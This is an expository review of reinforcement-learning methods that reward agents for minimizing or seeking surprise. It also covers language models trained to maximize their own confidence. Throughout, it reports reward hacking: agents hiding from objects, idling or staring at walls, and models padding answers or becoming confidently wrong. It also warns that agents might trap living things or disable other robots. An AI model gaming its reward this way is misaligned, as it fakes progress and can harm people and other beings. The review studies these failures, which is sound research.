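- In OneRoomCapture3D, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or trap it against a wall. Episodes last 150 steps.

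They compared their rewards with SMiRL applied to observations and with empowerment, which rewards control over future observations. A random policy provided a lower reference point, and an "oracle" with access to hidden information or the task reward showed roughly how much control was possible. They trained each method three times for 5 million steps and tested each trained agent for 50 episodes.

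The SMiRL agents tended to hide from moving objects. In TwoRoom, they often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving. The empowerment agents looked at the objects in TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D somewhat more often than the random policy did, but didn't control them. Agents rewarded for information gain found the objects and watched them without interfering. In Doom, for example, they turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the center of the screen.

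The IC2 reward and the sum of niche creation and information gain gave the best control overall, and Rhinehart and colleagues report that their method came close to expert performance in several environments. The IC2 agent usually froze the bouncing box, while the agent with the combined reward often trapped it against a wall, where it kept bouncing back and forth. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this remaining movement earned the second agent extra information gain. The goat example supports this, since the combined reward there is the same for watching as for fencing.

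The niche-creation agent in Doom partly avoided seeing monsters. It shot the first ones it saw, then turned back and forth over the area it had just cleared, so few others came into view. The IC2 agent usually kept turning in one direction and shot monsters reliably. IC2's tolerance of uncertainty may have helped, as Rhinehart and colleagues believe. Another possible reason is that a real agent can rarely keep its beliefs as constant as the agent that never looks at the goat. Every chance sighting changes them, and removing the object prevents further changes.

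The results are good evidence that whether an agent hides depends partly on what its reward measures, because the SMiRL agents had the same environments and the same chance to explore while learning to act. They are weaker evidence about the real world. In two of the environments, a single action could permanently stop an object, while containing a real goat would require a fence and someone to maintain it. The goal also doesn't account for the goat's interests. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such an agent might trap or destroy living things, or disable other robots, to make them predictable.

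### When the model leaves something out

A belief-based reward works only for things the model represents. If the model doesn't represent the goat, the goat's wandering adds nothing to the agent's uncertainty, and the agent has no reason to look for the goat. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent whose model doesn't represent moving objects could choose not to move. The exploration policy reduces this risk by searching for things the model predicts badly, but it can't help with objects it never encounters.

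The model must also represent how things change while they are out of view. If the model had the goat stay wherever the agent last saw it, one glance would make the agent certain of the goat's location. The agent could then turn away and get as much reward as if it had built the fence, even though its belief would usually be false.

Rhinehart and colleagues did not let the control policy's training adjust the latent model. They did this for simplicity, but it also prevents a reward for certainty from changing the model directly. Otherwise, training might produce a model that ignores the goat, which would be much easier than catching it. Experiments with language models lack this separation, because the reward measures the uncertainty of the same network that chooses the words.

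### Language models rewarded for confidence

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to solve math problems by rewarding them for making these distributions less uncertain. This is known as entropy minimization, or more broadly as reinforcement learning from internal feedback. One common reward is

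r = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ)

where pₜ is the distribution before token t and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Another uses the average of ln pₜ(token written), which has the same form as SMiRL's ln p(s) but measures how unsurprising the model's own words are. Neither checks whether the answer is right. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely.

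Training with the entropy reward can improve accuracy. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on 30 harder problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format produced 77.4% and 15.6%, so formatting explains only part of the improvement. For both tests, the researchers trained the model on the same problems they used to evaluate it, though without the answers.

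Longer training on a larger set of problems gave worse results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models on 7,500 problems with three confidence rewards. One was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. With this reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 training steps, then fell to 45.4% after 80. Their breakdown of its answers shows where the early gain came from:

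| Training steps | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Not in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

In the first 20 steps, the model learned to present its answers properly but solved no more problems than before, and by step 40 it was solving fewer.

One division problem shows how rewarding confidence can help at first and then do harm. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps with the entropy reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80, it added up the terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Zhang and colleagues also found that training with self-certainty made words such as "but" and "wait" less common in this model's answers. These words often come at points of high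 uncertainty, so a reward for confidence discourages them even when they introduce a useful correction.

The two studies conflict on models that had already learned to follow instructions. Prabhudesai and colleagues found gains for such models, but when Zhang and colleagues used the entropy reward on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its MATH500 score fell from 63.6% to 52.4% in 40 steps and training then collapsed. The models differ in size, and the amount of training data probably matters too. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a small set of problems could avoid collapse, so it is safer to adapt a model to one particular test than to train it on a large collection.

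### Cheap ways to become confident

He and colleagues argue that these rewards produce both the gains and the losses by sharpening a model's existing preferences. Their analysis starts with a related reward, which gives 1 to each answer that agrees with the majority of the model's attempts and 0 to the rest. If each round of training reached its optimum, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behavior. With β = 1, the majority answer would rise from 60% of attempts to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds, whether it is right or wrong.

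They then trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for the average log probability of its own words. On 22 of them, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Sharpening therefore helps when a model's most confident answers tend to be correct, and does harm when they don't.

The exact formula determines which shortcuts are available. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer less than 0.00003. He and colleagues found that a model trained with this reward began to write answers that were too short.

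Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but favors repetition. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with an entropy of 1 each. If the model adds 180 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls from 1 to about 0.11, although the answer is no better. He and colleagues found that both averaged rewards led to this kind of padding. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) had predicted that the entropy reward would make a model collapse into repetitive text and confirmed this in a test on a small model.

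That paper instead uses self-certainty, which He and colleagues found to be one of the slowest rewards to fail, but it can still fail completely. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on self-certainty alone. Between steps 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one example, a model listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 several times but left out 142, although it had already calculated 284/2 = 142. Its self-certainty was higher than at its most accurate stage of training.

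Lu and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, which sorts the tokens of each answer by self-certainty and compares answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. To earn a reward, an answer must beat at least three quarters of its competitors, each at eight or more levels, so a few very confident passages are not enough. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 39.2% on 12 tests before training and 45.3% at the end. The stricter comparison makes confidence a more reliable guide, but an answer that is confidently wrong throughout can still win. *DE-Venus* (2026), a recent training framework, still offers several confidence rewards and warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

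These language models reduce uncertainty about what they will write next, not about a world they sense. A Tetris agent that always dropped its pieces in the left-hand column would be certain of its own moves, but the blocks would soon reach the top. SMiRL would penalize it for the changing board, while a reward for confidence in its own actions would give it the highest possible score. The language-model experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a surprise-minimizing animal would stay in a dark room. They show that an agent can earn a reward for low uncertainty without learning anything about the question it is answering. A reward based on running a program or checking a proof doesn't have this weakness, because the result doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

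### Choosing what can surprise the agent

Berseth and colleagues say that a surprise minimizer's behavior depends strongly on its state representation. Adding or removing a type of observation changes what can surprise the agent, so they suggest that engineers could specify tasks by choosing what the agent observes instead of writing a reward for each task. They leave the idea for future research, but the agents that hid from moving particles and the models that padded their answers show why engineers would need to choose the observations carefully.

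Suppose an engineer wants a robot to keep a kitchen tidy and rewards it for familiar camera images. The robot can earn the reward by pointing its camera at the wall. If the reward instead depends on the positions of all the objects on the counter, whether or not the camera can see them, looking away no longer helps, but the robot can sweep everything into a drawer. Including the contents of the drawers would prevent that. If the engineer also includes the position of the cook, the robot has a reason to keep the cook from moving. The engineer therefore has to decide which things should stay predictable and which should be free to change, and then look for the easiest way a robot could make the first group predictable. These decisions largely specify the robot's goal, as a reward function would, even if the formula has no term for tidiness.

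## Static environments and agents that both seek and avoid surprise

If nobody uses a kitchen, a robot rewarded for keeping it predictable gets the most reward by standing still, however carefully an engineer has chosen the robot's observations. Fickinger et al. and Hugessen et al. both saw SMiRL agents become idle, so each group trained agents that sometimes seek surprise and sometimes avoid it.

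### Where the agents did nothing

Hugessen and colleagues used a small maze of 10 by 10 cells in which only the agent moves. If the density model treats each cell separately, as in Tetris, and its frequencies stay between 0.01 and 0.99, then stepping into the next cell after a long wait adds about 9.2 to the agent's surprise, because the old cell is unexpectedly empty and the new one unexpectedly full. In the Haunted House, a safe room at the end of the journey made up for such increases. No part of the maze is calmer than the rest, so the agent learned to stay where it was.

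When Furutanpey and Dustdar repeated the test, the average SMiRL agent reached the exit only 1% of the time, even in its best stretch of 20 episodes. Yet the same reward had led Hugessen and colleagues' agents to chase butterflies on a large open map.

Fickinger and colleagues used a map of several rooms in which the agent sees only a 5-by-5 window of cells. Some rooms are empty. Others contain lights that change color at random, and some have a switch that stops the lights. The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. This world isn't static, but the agent can avoid seeing it change, much as the lamp robot could by looking at the ceiling.

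The surprise-avoiding agent still learned to press the switches about as often as the agent that Fickinger and colleagues designed to replace it, because stopping the lights it could see reduced its surprise. But once its own view was calm, it had no reason to look for more lights.

### A formal definition of a dark room

Fickinger and colleagues define a dark room as a state s with

H(O | S = s) = min H(O | S = s′)

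where the minimum runs over all states s′, and H(O | S = s) is the entropy of what the agent observes in state s. A dark room is therefore any state whose observations are at least as predictable as those of every other state. It can be brightly lit. If every room had the same flashing light, every room would be a dark room.

The definition uses the entropy of the input and leaves out the agent's expectations, so it suits Friston's theory poorly but suits SMiRL well, because SMiRL's reward contains no fixed expectations.

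To explain why a surprise avoider stays in such a room, Fickinger and colleagues assume that no two states can produce the same observation. The entropy of everything the agent sees then splits into two parts:

H(observations) = average of H(O | S = s) + H(states)

The entropy of an agent's observations has two parts, the noise in the places it visits and how widely it spreads its time among them. Suppose a house has two dark rooms that look different and a third room with a light that shows eight colors at random. An agent that stays in one dark room has an entropy of 0. If it divides its time equally between the two dark rooms, its entropy is 0.69, even though neither room contains any noise. If it stays in the room with the light, its entropy is 2.08. The best policy for minimizing entropy is therefore to stay in one dark room.

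The assumption about observations does not quite fit the experiments, because an agent that faces a wall may see the same thing in different rooms.

### Two policies that take turns

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy, Adversarial Surprise, gives one agent two policies. The Explore policy controls the agent for a fixed number of steps, then the Control policy takes over, and the two keep alternating. The Control policy receives a reward of ln p(o) for each observation o, like a SMiRL agent that can't see the whole state. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of the Control policy's reward on its next turn.

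The Explore policy therefore gets no reward for surprise during its own turn. Watching the flashing lights during that turn brings it no reward if the Control policy can quickly switch them off or walk away. In practice, only surprise in the second half of the Control policy's turn counts. If the turn lasts 32 steps, the Control policy has 16 steps to recover, and it can accept some surprise during them to make its surroundings calmer later.

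The agent is also less likely to get stuck in one dark room. Each dark room is unfamiliar until the agent has spent time in it during the current episode, so the Explore policy can raise the Control policy's surprise by taking the agent so far from the familiar room that it has to settle in a new one.

The theorem that Fickinger and colleagues prove about this game depends on dark rooms being close at hand. If T is the length of the Control policy's turn, it makes these assumptions:

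- Every state has a dark room within T steps, and the agent can get back from there within T steps too.
- From every state, the Control policy can make sure that it is in a dark room at exactly step T.
- Whenever the agent can reach a dark room within T steps, it can also return within T steps.

The conclusion is that, if both policies play optimally, every state in the environment lies within T steps of a state the agent visits.

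The proof uses the two-part formula. The Control policy always ends in a dark room, so the noise at the end of its turn is the same whatever the Explore policy does. The Explore policy can gain only by making the agent end in a wider range of dark rooms. If the Control policy always retreated to the same room, the Explore policy could hand over control at a place from which reaching that room takes more than T steps, and the Control policy would have to find another. The Explore policy can repeat this until no such place remains.

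The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because an agent can satisfy the theorem by always returning to one dark room, as long as that room is within T steps of everything else. The proof also lets the Explore policy choose any starting point for the Control policy, but in the actual game the Explore policy has a limited number of steps and starts wherever the last turn ended. The remedy depends on dark rooms, too. If the Control policy couldn't reach a calm place in time, the Explore policy could leave it in front of the flashing lights every turn, which would bring back the noisy-television problem.

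### Rooms, Atari and Doom

On the map with several rooms, the Adversarial Surprise agent visited more rooms than the other agents, both within an episode and over all of training. The random lights distracted the RND agent. Asymmetric self-play, in which one policy sets a goal by reaching it and another tries to reach the same goal, also failed because the first policy could easily produce a pattern of random lights that the second could not reproduce.

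A simpler experiment shows how the competition develops. The map has one noisy room and one dark room, joined by a door that the agent can lock. The policies take turns of 32 steps each, in the order Control, Explore, Control. The Control policy first learned to walk into the dark room. The Explore policy then learned to go back to the noisy room and stand as far from the door as possible, so that the Control policy couldn't return in time. Finally, the Control policy learned to use its first turn to lock the agent in the dark room.

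Fickinger and colleagues rightly present this as the emergence of a more complex skill, though the skill is shutting oneself in a dark room more securely. It also undermines the coverage theorem's assumption that the agent can leave a dark room as easily as it entered.

The researchers then trained agents without task reward on four Atari games (Freeway, Berzerk, Assault and Space Invaders) and on TakeCover, the Doom scenario with fireballs. They used the game score only to judge the results. Adversarial Surprise did better overall than SMiRL, RND and asymmetric self-play. SMiRL did well in Freeway, but it did poorly elsewhere because it hid from enemies. In Assault and Space Invaders, which have negative entropy gaps, hiding was presumably an easier way to reduce disorder than playing well.

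According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained each method six times and compared the best three runs from each. The scores therefore show what each method can achieve and may overstate its usual performance.

### Letting a bandit choose

Hugessen and colleagues use one policy, whose reward in each episode is either SMiRL's ln p(state) or its negative. A multi-armed bandit selects the reward for each episode. This is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options and learns their payoffs from the results.

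The bandit can't use the task score, because the agent is supposed to learn without one. Its feedback after episode m is instead

f = | H(episode m) − H(random) | / H(random)

where H(episode m) is the entropy of the density model at the end of the episode, and H(random) is the average for an agent that acts at random. The researchers measure H(random) once, before training. The reasoning is that a random agent exerts no control, so an agent whose entropy ends up far from the random level, in either direction, must be controlling something.

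Before each episode, the bandit picks the option with the higher value of

average feedback so far + c √(ln m / N)

where N is the number of times it has tried that option and c is a constant. The second term favors the option it has tried less often. The policy receives the bandit's choice as part of its input, so it knows which reward it is earning.

Suppose a random agent on a large map has an entropy of 60. An agent that catches butterflies lowers it to 30, and one that dodges them raises it to 63. The feedback is 0.5 for avoiding surprise and 0.05 for seeking it, so the bandit chooses avoiding surprise. On a small map, a random agent already runs into most of the butterflies. If its entropy is 20, catching the rest might lower it to 15, and dodging them all might raise it to 30. The feedback is now 0.25 for avoiding surprise and 0.5 for seeking it, so the bandit chooses seeking surprise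 and the agent learns to dodge butterflies.

The results, averaged over five training runs, followed this pattern:

| Environment | Agent that avoids surprise | Agent that seeks surprise | Agent with the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Stands still | Finds the goal | Seeks surprise and finds the goal |
| Tetris | Solves the game | Does not solve it | Avoids surprise and solves the game |
| Butterflies, large map | Catches butterflies | Avoids them | Avoids surprise and catches more than half |
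| Butterflies, small map | Catches most of them | Avoids them | Seeks surprise and avoids butterflies |

The bandit stopped the agent from idling in the maze without harming its play in Tetris. On the small butterfly map, though, it chose the reward that led to a worse score. Hugessen and colleagues examined this failure by varying the number of butterflies on the large map. The agent learned to avoid the butterflies when the map was crowded and caught almost all of them when there were very few. At densities in between, the bandit kept switching between the two rewards because both changed the entropy by about the same amount.

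The feedback measures how much an agent changes its surroundings, not whether the change is useful. A robot in the kitchen might move the entropy further from the random level by throwing plates around than by putting them away, and the bandit would then favor throwing.

A related problem appeared in the MinAtar games. The bandit again picked whichever reward changed the entropy more, and in the simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, the agent scored about as well as one trained on the game score. But skilled play in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix leaves entropy near the level of random play, so by the bandit's measure it would earn feedback close to zero, as if the player had no control.

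### The conflict over Freeway

In the original Atari version of Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Fickinger and colleagues report that SMiRL did well there, and that seeking novelty can lead to low scores. Hugessen and colleagues found the opposite. Their surprise avoider scored zero, while their surprise seeker did almost as well as the agent with the bandit. The conflict is odd because Berseth, who developed SMiRL, is an author of both papers. The set-ups differed in several ways:

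| | Fickinger and colleagues | Hugessen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the policy directly | Deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action |
| Density model | A Gaussian for each pixel of four frames, shrunk to 20 by 20 | A Gaussian for each pixel of the image |
| Policy's input | Recent frames, density model and step number | Recent frames, density model and choice of reward |
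| History starts afresh | After each lost life | At each new episode |
| Runs reported | Best three of six | All five |

Given this reward, we should expect a score of zero. The cars keep moving whatever the chicken does. If it waits at the roadside, no car hits it and its part of the picture never changes. Fickinger and colleagues attribute SMiRL's success to low entropy in Freeway going with staying alive and not getting hit, but a chicken that never starts crossing also keeps entropy low, stays alive and avoids getting hit.

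The size of the image may explain part of the difference. The chicken takes up very little of the 20-by-20-pixel image, and the density model's reward depends mostly on the cars, so the reward may be nearly the same for crossing and waiting. A policy that happened to settle on always moving up would score points without any skill, because the chicken can keep walking after a car knocks it back. Reporting the best three of six runs would make such a lucky policy more likely to appear in the results.

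The other differences are harder to assess. The rule about lost lives probably made no difference, since a collision in Freeway doesn't cost the player a life. The learning algorithm could matter a lot, but neither study changed one component at a time. For now, Hugessen and colleagues' result is the better guide to what the reward encourages, because it includes every run and fits how the game works. Their result also makes Freeway weak evidence for SMiRL.

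### Two sets of skills

The bandit commits the agent to one reward for a whole episode. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the same agent may need both rewards. Their example is a household robot that does routine chores but may one day have to put out a fire.

Their method, MOSS, trains one network with two sets of skills, one for seeking surprise and one for avoiding it. Each skill is a way of behaving that the network adopts when it receives a particular list of numbers as extra input. The numbers are positive for skills that seek surprise and negative for skills that avoid it. The agent uses the surprise-seeking skills for the first half of every episode and the others for the rest. A change of state counts as surprising if it differs greatly from even the most similar changes in a sample of past experience.

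The agents trained for 2 million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a specific task with a reward. The researchers tested four tasks on each of three simulated robots, with 12 runs per task. The table gives each robot's average score over its four tasks. Zhao and colleagues built their method from CIC, which seeks surprise. Adversarial Surprise has two policies, and the table shows the scores of the better one.

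| Robot | MOSS | CIC | RND | Adversarial Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 791 | 783 | 554 | 579 |
| Four-legged robot | 676 | 524 | 648 | 420 |
| Robot arm | 150 | 145 | 102 | 141 |

MOSS had the best average for all three robots, but nearly all of its advantage over CIC comes from the four-legged robot. RND, which only seeks novelty, did almost as well on that robot, so the improvement may reflect a weakness of CIC more than the benefit of learning to avoid surprise.

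Two other tests give the combination more support. When the researchers added random noise to about 30% of the walker's actions, CIC's performance dropped while MOSS's hardly changed. MOSS also beat a pure surprise avoider in two Doom scenarios that should suit avoidance, by 63,497 to 51,793 in TakeCover and 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine. The researchers report no Doom score for a pure surprise seeker. The pure avoider did poorly on the walker tasks.

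These experiments measure how useful the skills are as a starting point, so they don't show whether the agent would be idle if left alone. If some of its surprise-avoiding skills amounted to standing still, the agent could ignore them once it had a task. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that switching halfway through the episode ignores what is happening at the time. If a fire started in the second half, the household robot would be trying to avoid surprise, which might mean leaving the room. They tried a more elaborate rule that performed better but needed tuning and extra computation.

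### One reward for exploring and settling down

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between opposite rewards makes learning harder, because the value of an action changes even when the environment doesn't. Their 2026 method, PRIME, aims to produce both kinds of behavior from one reward:

reward = information gain − λ × unpredictability

Information gain is what the agent expects to learn about how its environment works. Unpredictability is the entropy that would remain in the next state even if the agent knew everything about the environment. λ is the weight on unpredictability.

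An agent with λ = 0.5 can press an unfamiliar switch, toss a fair coin or stand still. The switch either turns on a light or does nothing, and it does the same thing every time. The agent considers both equally likely. Pressing the switch has an expected information gain of 0.69 and no lasting unpredictability, so its reward is 0.69. Tossing the coin yields no information gain and remains unpredictable, so its reward is −0.5 × 0.69 = −0.35. Standing still earns 0. The agent therefore presses the switch first. Pressing it again earns 0, so the agent then has no reason to prefer it to standing still.

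The actual algorithm estimates these quantities indirectly. The table compares it with the other methods over 15 runs. The maze figures are success rates in each method's best 20-episode stretch.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

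Disagreement rewards the agent for going where several learned models make different predictions. PRIME did reasonably well in both environments with the same settings, as its designers intended. But RND did too, and it did better than PRIME in the maze. The experiments did not include the bandit or MOSS, so they can't show whether a single reward is better than switching.

The way PRIME's situations were described also encouraged it to catch butterflies. In practice, PRIME estimates information gain by counting how often the agent has taken each action in each situation, and the designers included the number of remaining butterflies in the description of a situation. Each catch therefore puts the agent in a less familiar situation and earns it a bonus. Without that number in the description, the agent would not have had this reason to catch butterflies.

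A reward for seeking surprise does not guarantee useful exploration either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) presents a small environment in which every policy that maximizes the entropy of visited states goes to an uninformative state and stays there.

PRIME's success in the maze faded, and by the end of training it reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. The success of every other method without a task reward also faded. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this because an agent that has learned how the maze works gets no more information from walking through it. With a task reward, 14 of 15 agents still reached the exit every time.
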